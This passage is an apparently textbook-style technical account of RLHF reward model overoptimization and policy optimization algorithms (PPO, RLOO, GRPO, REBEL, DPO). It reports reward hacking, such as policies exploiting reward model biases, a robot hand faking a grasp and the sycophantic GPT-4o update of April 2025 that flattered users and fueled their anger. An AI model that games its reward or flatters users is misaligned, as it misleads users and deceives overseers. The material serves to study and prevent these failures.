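A developer can also optimize against a reward model without changing any weights. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ means stronger optimization. The KL divergence between the selected responses and the policy's ordinary ones has a simple formula:

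$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This gives about 3.2 for the best of 64 and 6.6 for the best of 2,048.

Stiennon and colleagues used this method to compare their reward models with ROUGE, a word-overlap metric. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from a supervised model and selected the one each metric scored highest. With ROUGE, human preference peaked at fewer samples and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models. So overoptimization also happens with fixed formulas, and replacing the reward model with one would have made it worse.

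In summarization experiments, best-of-N and PPO produced summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although the PPO policy was further from the supervised model in KL divergence. So the same KL divergence can correspond to different amounts of optimization, depending on the method.

### Measuring the decline with a substitute for people

Measuring the rise and fall precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. This was the "gold" standard, and they defined its score as the true reward.

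The policy generated pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept a tenth of them for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They could do this as often as they liked, because the gold model's scores cost almost nothing.

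They express the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO, the true reward follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d).$$

The starting policy has a reward of zero. In both formulas, $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains from following the proxy, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce those gains. Both values depend on the proxy's size and the amount of its training data.

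Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-N sampling. The table follows the true reward as $N$ increases.

| Responses sampled | KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$. Beyond that point, it falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. The best of 60,000 responses is about as good as the best of four, but takes 15,000 times as much computation to generate.

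For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it reaches 1.8 at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls back to zero at about 148.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the best fits, so no theory guarantees them. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. But the best-of-N formula, chosen using values of $N$ up to 1,000, successfully predicted the results up to 60,000.

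Larger proxies withstood more optimization. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved results, but making four passes over the same ones didn't.

Larger policies don't seem to exploit a reward model more aggressively than smaller ones. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. However, the researchers tested only two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its reward model on purpose. They warn that the trends may not hold for models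 that are.

The gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy picked the right answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the right answer.

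The experiments therefore measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people, or how far people's choices differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, from the 2017 work on human preferences, that learned to appear to grasp a ball. The human judges had rewarded the appearance of grasping, so a perfect model of their choices would have done the same.

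### Typical symptoms

Longer answers are the best-documented symptom. Reward models tend to overrate length, and a policy can exploit this far beyond anything in the comparisons. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarization policy, its summaries doubled in length, although the summaries labelers had preferred in the comparisons were only slightly longer than those they had rejected. The amount of text copied from the post also doubled. Gao and colleagues also mention InstructGPT-style policies that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

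Formatting can change just as much. In a dialogue dataset, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training, about half of the policy's responses did. When the reward measured only whether a summary agreed with its source, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

InstructGPT's long hedges probably came from the instruction for labelers to reward expressions of uncertainty, so the reward model may have learned their choices correctly. A more accurate reward model wouldn't fix the hedging, but different instructions might.

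The evidence for a loss of variety is thinner. In Stiennon's overoptimized summaries, the policy used almost the same stock phrases for very different posts. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), policies trained through several rounds without being reset lost so much entropy that later rounds could hardly improve them. Lower entropy means that a policy's choice of words is more predictable. PPO learns by comparing the outcomes of different responses, so a policy that always writes the same thing has little to learn from.

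### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

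OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, published on May 2, explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which cover things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the other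 changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs data has 20%, the candid answer scores $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ points higher overall. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and the policy learns to flatter instead.

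OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they weren't specifically checking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, users seemed to like the update. OpenAI trusted the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

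The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings by agreeing with people would do well on this test for the same reason it did well in training.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that users' stored memories and fresher data may also have contributed. It gives no measurements of the separate changes and doesn't say which reinforcement learning algorithm it used. This may not have been overoptimization in the strict sense, because the users who clicked thumbs-up may really have preferred the flattering answers at that moment. If so, the clicks recorded their reactions accurately but were a poor guide to what was good for them.

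OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and planning a trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that developers need to limit optimization and improve the reward at the same time. Limiting optimization doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and even a better reward fails if the policy optimizes it hard enough.

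The KL penalty is the usual way to limit this. Gao and colleagues varied its coefficient and found that the true (gold) reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. At a given distance, penalized policies had higher proxy rewards but no higher gold rewards. The researchers caution that this finding could be sensitive to their training settings.

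This is compatible with the InstructGPT result that labelers rated outputs poorly when there was no penalty. In a run of fixed length, a policy without a penalty may go past the peak. If Gao and colleagues are right, stopping that run sooner would have worked about as well as adding the penalty.

Both methods limit good changes as well as bad ones. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point when doing so actually improves it. A small, targeted change to the policy can also alter its behavior substantially even when the KL divergence is small.

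With early stopping, it is also hard to know when to stop. The proxy's score keeps rising after the quality of the outputs has peaked, so the developer needs another measure. People can judge samples from several stages of training, but this is slow and expensive. A second reward model is cheaper, but it may share the first one's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated outputs with both a larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the proxy, and PaLM 2, a general language model that had never seen those comparisons. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, so a developer relying on the larger reward model alone would probably have stopped too late.

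### Collecting fresh comparisons

Instead of stopping, a developer can collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Its training data then includes the kind of text the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues calculate what this should achieve if a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln k).$$

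With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ again, a single run to $d = 8$, well past the peak, gives a true reward of 1.35. Four runs of length 2 would give a total of 5.8. That total is surely too optimistic, because it assumes that the fourth round of training is as productive as the first and that distances add up.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of labelers. The gap between proxy and true reward shrank from round to round, but the gains diminished after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The benefit was clearest for policies that had moved far from their starting point. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, true rewards were negative for first-round policies but stayed positive for later ones.

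Training each reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was safest, because a policy that continued from the previous round often couldn't lose the behavior it had learned by exploiting an earlier reward model.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how retraining the reward model can make things worse. The next reward model learns from the policy's responses, so if the policy concentrates on responses that the current reward model overrates, the new data can reinforce the error. In small-scale experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. They add a penalty to the policy's training that accounts for the policy's effect on the next reward model. This prevented the collapse in toy problems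 and in a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model. In their analysis, each reward model learns only from the current policy's responses, whereas Wolf's best results came from also keeping the old comparisons, which may offer some protection.

All these experiments used simulated judgments. Real labelers would find the later rounds harder, because people agree least often when both responses come from the same trained policy.

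### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that scores too high on one may not score too high on the rest. An ensemble scores each response with several models and combines the scores, for example by taking the average or the median. Reward models have no natural zero point, which would have made the median meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues first had to train theirs to keep their scores centered near zero.

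They compared ensembles of five models. When the reward models picked the best of several summaries, an automatic judge preferred the result to the supervised model's summary in these shares of cases:

| Reward model | Preferred |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, each pretrained separately | 90.0% |

Ensembles also helped with PPO. The judge's scores often fell during training against a single reward model, but rarely fell during training against an ensemble of separately pretrained ones. Pretraining five models from scratch is expensive, so most ensembles fine-tune their reward models from the same pretrained model.

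Even the best ensembles did not prevent the doubled length or the spread of lists, because all five members rewarded them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Averaging reduces independent errors at a predictable rate, so with five equally noisy models, the variance of the error falls to a fifth. An error that all the models share stays the same size however many models are averaged, and the policy can exploit it.

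### Correcting for length

Length is the most familiar bias, so many developers correct for it directly, for example by deducting reward for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO, and deducted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens.

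The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues explain that the penalty removed one easy way to raise the policy's score, and training pushed the policy toward another.

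*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It found that a length correction changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not relieve overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, so the rise and fall in quality doesn't depend on using PPO.

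Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction has removed a bias or only moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. To find out, the developer has to optimize a policy against the corrected reward and look for changes in the policy's other behaviors, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show it worked.

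## Can a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm replace PPO?

Schulman and colleagues designed PPO for policies that start out random and often collect rewards throughout an episode. A language model starts from supervised fine-tuning and gets one score at the end of each response. Several simpler algorithms therefore drop the value model, and some also drop clipping. They can use the same reward model as PPO, so they can be compared on how much they improve the policy with the same scores.

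### The case against the value model

The value model is often about as large as the policy, so it requires a lot of extra memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives this as a reason for dropping the value model. DeepSeek also dropped it when aligning a general-purpose model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

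The value model's task is also hard. It has to predict a half-written response's final score, which depends on what the policy writes next, and it has only one score per response to learn from.

Ahmadian and colleagues found too little noise in the advantages to justify the bias that a value model introduces. They also see no reason to treat tokens as separate actions, because the model receives only KL penalties until the response is finished.

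### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the basic policy gradient method. If the whole response is one action, its gradient estimate is

$$\big(R(x, y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $R(x, y)$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. The baseline $b$ stands for the reward that was expected. A simple choice is the average of all rewards so far, but this ignores the prompt. On an easy prompt, even a poor response may beat the average, and REINFORCE would make it more likely.

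REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

RLOO's baseline for a response doesn't depend on that response, so its gradient estimate is unbiased. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLOO as keeping REINFORCE's memory savings while reducing its variance.

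A leave-one-out baseline requires more sampling. If the rewards for a prompt's $k$ responses are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, each advantage has variance $\sigma^2\big(1 + \frac{1}{k-1}\big)$. This is twice the variance with a perfect baseline when $k = 2$, a third more when $k = 4$, and less than 2% more when $k = 64$.

### GRPO and the standard deviation

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

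$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}.$$

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 1, 0, 0 and 3. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.22.

| Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 1.63 |

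Both methods leave the first response alone, make the second and third less likely, and make the fourth more likely. Including a response's own reward in the average shrinks each advantage from 4/3 of its reward's distance from the mean to the distance itself. Since this scales every advantage by the same factor, the important difference between the methods is the division.

Now suppose the responses to another prompt score 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.3. The RLOO advantages are a tenth as large as before, so this prompt has much less influence on the update. The GRPO advantages are unchanged. GRPO's approach helps when the scale of the rewards varies from prompt to prompt for no good reason. But if the reward model gives four equally good responses slightly different scores, GRPO weights those differences as heavily as large ones.

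With rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to prompts that are very hard or very easy. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem in one of eight attempts and an easier one in four of eight. The total size of the advantages for the hard problem is 44% of that for the easier one under RLOO, and 66% under GRPO. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the policy update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) avoids wasting updates on such problems by storing only samples with nonzero advantages until it has a full batch.

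GRPO keeps more of PPO than RLOO does. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, but still computes a probability ratio for each token and clips it. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) points out that, apart from the KL term, GRPO aims to optimize the same objective as PPO and changes only how it estimates the advantage. In the original experiments, DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question. It made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

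### REBEL: learning from differences in reward

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, replace the policy gradient with a regression problem. They start from the policy that would maximize the reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy, $\pi_t$. As with a penalty for leaving the reference model, the solution multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales, where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. The rescaling factor is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. REBEL therefore samples two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and minimizes

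$$\left( \frac{1}{\eta}\left[ \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} \right] - \big[ r(x, y) - r(x, y') \big] \right)^2.$$

Suppose the responses score 3 and 1, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The loss is zero when the log ratios differ by 0.2, which means the better response has become 22% more likely relative to the worse one. The pair then produces no gradient, so REBEL needs neither a value model nor clipping.

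Gao, Chang and colleagues prove that if the regression predicts reward differences well on the sampled responses, one of the resulting policies will do nearly as well as any policy whose responses the samples cover. REBEL is close to RLOO, since each response in a pair acts as the other's baseline. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a squared-error objective on fresh responses that is equivalent to RLOO.

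### Head-to-head results on preference rewards

Ahmadian and colleagues compared several algorithms on Reddit summaries and on a dialogue dataset. GPT-4 judged each policy's output against a human-written summary or, for dialogue, the reply that people had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
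|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, four responses | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RAFT fine-tunes the policy on the best response in each group and discards the rest. With the same number of responses, RLOO had a higher win rate on every task, so the worse responses also contain useful information. RAFT's results also worsened more when the researchers added noise to the rewards, because noise can change which response ranks first.

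The policy gradient method in the fifth row keeps a learned baseline for every token but sets $\lambda$ to 1 and doesn't clip. Replacing that baseline with a simple running average gained 0.3 to 3 points. Switching from the running average to RLOO with four responses gained another 6 to 9 points. Most of RLOO's advantage over the policy gradient method therefore came from sampling several responses, not from removing the value model.

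The PPO baseline also looks weak. On dialogue with Llama 7B, its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO. On summaries, Huang and colleagues got much better results from PPO with the same 6.9-billion-parameter model. Gao, Chang and colleagues list Huang's win rate as 77.6%, close to RLOO's 77.9% and REBEL's 78.1%. These differences are too small to rank the methods, since REBEL's result had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three runs. The win rates also aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-3.5 judged Huang's summaries and GPT-4 judged the others. Huang and colleagues implemented PPO carefully but used a single learning rate without tuning it, so even their result may understate PPO's performance.

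Gao, Chang and colleagues ran PPO themselves with smaller models. With 1.4 billion parameters, REBEL won 55.1% of comparisons and PPO won 51.7%. With 2.8 billion, REBEL won 70.2% and PPO won 67.4%. REBEL's policies had also moved slightly further from the reference model. At 2.8 billion parameters, REBEL took less time and memory per batch than either PPO, which updates two networks, or RLOO with four responses, which generates twice as much text as REBEL.

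The best evidence against PPO comes from a much larger model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with PPO and with RLOO, using the same reward model and prompts. Models from the GPT-4 family judged the results on three benchmarks: Arena Hard, which consists of difficult questions from users; AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for response length; and MT-Bench, which gives a score out of 10.

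| | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 | 1,843 |
| RLOO, four responses | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 |

Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation here, because the researchers tried 75 settings for PPO and only eight for RLOO. Response length can't explain the whole gap either, since RLOO led by 14 points on the test that corrects for length. But RLOO sampled four times as many responses per training step and used 64 node-hours of computing, compared with 50 for PPO. PPO was so unstable that the researchers saved a copy of the model every two steps. The best copies came after 26 steps in the first of two rounds and 40 in the second. They suspect bias in the value model, but didn't test this by changing how they trained it.

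The follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), used RLOO because of this result and didn't run PPO again. RLOO raised Llama 3.3 70B Instruct's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0 with the best of three reward models but only to 69.8 with the worst, so the reward model can evidently matter about as much as the algorithm.

For ordinary preference training, RLOO is a reasonable first choice. It has less to tune, and a well-implemented PPO has at best matched it in these comparisons. The evidence that PPO is inherently worse is weaker because it depends on baselines that were poor or unstable. All of these results rely on language models as judges. Ahmadian and colleagues also didn't study overoptimization, which matters because an algorithm that raises the reward faster can start exploiting the reward model's errors sooner.

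### The case for keeping a value model

RLOO and GRPO normally give every token in a response the same advantage. If a long solution contains one mistake and ends with the wrong answer, they make the correct steps less likely along with the mistake. Correct steps also appear in successful solutions, so these errors partly cancel, but only over many samples. A good value model would predict a lower reward right after the mistake, so PPO could reduce the probability of that step in particular.

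*VAPO*, from the Chinese company ByteDance, makes this argument for long mathematical reasoning. It adds that a value model can generalize from one response to another and so make better use of each sample, but that training one well enough is difficult.

VAPO trains the value model before PPO begins, as Yuan and colleagues did, and also adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l},$$

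where $l$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, $\lambda$ would be 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Each advantage then depends mainly on a stretch of text equal to about 5% of the response, whatever its length. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, that stretch is always about 20 tokens.

Starting from the pretrained Qwen2.5 32B, VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Ordinary PPO scored about 5, and DAPO, a group-based method built on GRPO, scored more than 10 points below VAPO. VAPO needed fewer updates than DAPO, and none of its runs crashed.

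VAPO's results show that PPO doesn't have to fail on long responses, but they don't isolate the effect of the value model, because VAPO also samples several responses per prompt, as GRPO does, borrows two changes from DAPO, and adds an imitation loss on correct answers. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) questions on theoretical grounds how accurate a value model can be over long chains of reasoning, although it doesn't dispute the results.

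Credit can also be assigned to individual tokens without a value model. *DeepSeekMath* tried a version of GRPO in which a second kind of reward model scores each step of a solution. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it. This requires a reward model that can judge unfinished solutions, so the difficulty shifts from training a value model to training the reward model.

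The benefit of token-level credit is much less clear for short, open-ended answers. A value model has little room to help with a 48-token summary, and the learned baseline brought no benefit in Ahmadian's comparison.

### Changes to clipping

An algorithm without a value model may still need clipping, depending on how many gradient steps it takes on each batch of responses. RLOO in its basic form takes one step on fresh responses, so clipping would have no effect. Developers who take several steps on each batch to save on generation still need some limit on how far the policy moves.

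Ordinary clipping restrains rare tokens most, because it limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, not the absolute change. DAPO introduced Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability. It leaves the lower limit unchanged, because loosening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to almost zero. VAPO uses Clip-Higher to keep the policy from losing variety too quickly.

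Other changes affect how tokens are averaged. GRPO averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token response. DAPO and VAPO weight all tokens in the batch equally, so errors in long responses are not underweighted. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) also averages within each response but uses a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extreme values. For ratios of 1, 1 and 8, the ordinary mean is 3.3 and the geometric mean is 2.

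*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (CFPO) replaces the clipped objective with

$$\rho_t \hat A - \frac{|\hat A|}{2\epsilon} (\rho_t - 1)^2.$$

With an advantage of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, CFPO's objective is highest at a ratio of 1.2. At a ratio of 1.5, PPO's gradient is zero, but CFPO's is −1.5, which moves the ratio back toward 1.2.

The researchers tested this on mathematics with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, training on each batch up to 16 times. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. CFPO stayed stable for longer, though two of the three base models still broke down at 16. Where both methods were stable, their accuracy was about the same, except on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where CFPO did worse with two of the models. CFPO's main benefit was that it could reuse samples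 more times before training became unstable.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on preference rewards using RLOO's advantages, once with clipping and once with the quadratic penalty. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the last column averages six tests of general ability.

| | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | IFEval | General ability |
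|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 6.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Clipping | 21.8 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| Clipping, no KL penalty | 22.1 | 8.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| CFPO | 20.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 22.5 | 11.6 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

With clipping, the responses grew longer as the reward rose, and the model lost much of its ability to follow precise instructions. CFPO reached similar scores on Arena Hard with less of both problems. However, the researchers used a software library's default settings without tuning either method. A lower learning rate might have reduced these problems somewhat in the clipped version too.

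### Changes to the KL penalty

Removing the KL penalty in that experiment hardly changed chat scores, but the clipped policy's general ability score fell by another 2.6 points. CFPO's fell by only 0.5, perhaps because its updates were already more conservative.

GRPO keeps the penalty but takes it out of the reward and adds it to the loss. For each token, the penalty is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

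which is never negative. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the penalty is $0.5 + 0.69 - 1 = 0.19$. The advantages then depend only on the scores, which makes them simpler to calculate.

The move also changes what the penalty discourages. The penalty's gradient, averaged over tokens the policy has just sampled, equals the gradient of the KL divergence with the reference model as the first argument. It therefore most strongly discourages the policy from dropping words the reference model uses, while the penalty in InstructGPT most strongly discourages it from adopting words the reference model avoids.

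Brown and colleagues instead build the penalty into the value estimate. Their method, KL-regularized Q-learning (KLQ), predicts the value of each possible next token as

$$Q(s, a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s).$$

Training $Q$ to match the observed returns changes the policy automatically, because the policy's probabilities are part of the formula. Brown and colleagues prove that the updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty between successive policies. With 1-billion-parameter models, KLQ earned about the same reward as PPO on summaries and dialogue, using the same compute per update, and a language model judge preferred its responses. The PPO baseline used a library's default settings, so a better-tuned PPO might have done as well with the judge.

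## Which training method suits which kind of feedback data?

PPO, RLOO and GRPO learn from responses the policy has just written, so they need something that can score any new response, such as a reward model or a program that checks answers. A fixed set of human judgments isn't enough by itself, because it covers only the responses people saw. The choice of algorithm therefore depends on whether the feedback can score new responses, and on whether each judgment rates one response or compares several.

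### Demonstrations

A demonstration shows one acceptable response to a prompt but not which responses to avoid. SFT can train the policy on it directly, without any other network.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open pretrained model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. The first was SFT on 9.01 million public examples, many of which came from other language models. After this stage alone, Amazon's model did better on instruction following and competition mathematics than GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's finished version, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. Amazon's model scored 5.7 points lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Test scores leveled off during the first of three passes over these examples, while the training loss kept falling.

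Demonstrations can also make reinforcement learning possible. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that had to write search queries. Before SFT, its queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check and received the same reward. After SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed, which gave reinforcement learning differences in reward to learn from.

### Comparisons and the derivation of DPO

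A developer can train a reward model on comparisons and then run PPO, or train the policy directly on the comparisons with DPO (Rafailov et al., 2023). Both methods start from the same objective. The derivation below follows *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou et al., 2026).

**1. Write down the objective.** For a single prompt $x$, the aim is to find the policy that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty:

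$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

**2. Find the best policy.** It has the form already given for PPO with a KL penalty, where $Z(x)$ is the normalizing term that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

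**3. Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

Substituting this expression for $r$ into the objective also shows that $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The objective becomes $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

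**4. Cancel the normalizing term.** Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ responses of 50 tokens. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $\beta \ln Z(x)$ is the same in both:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

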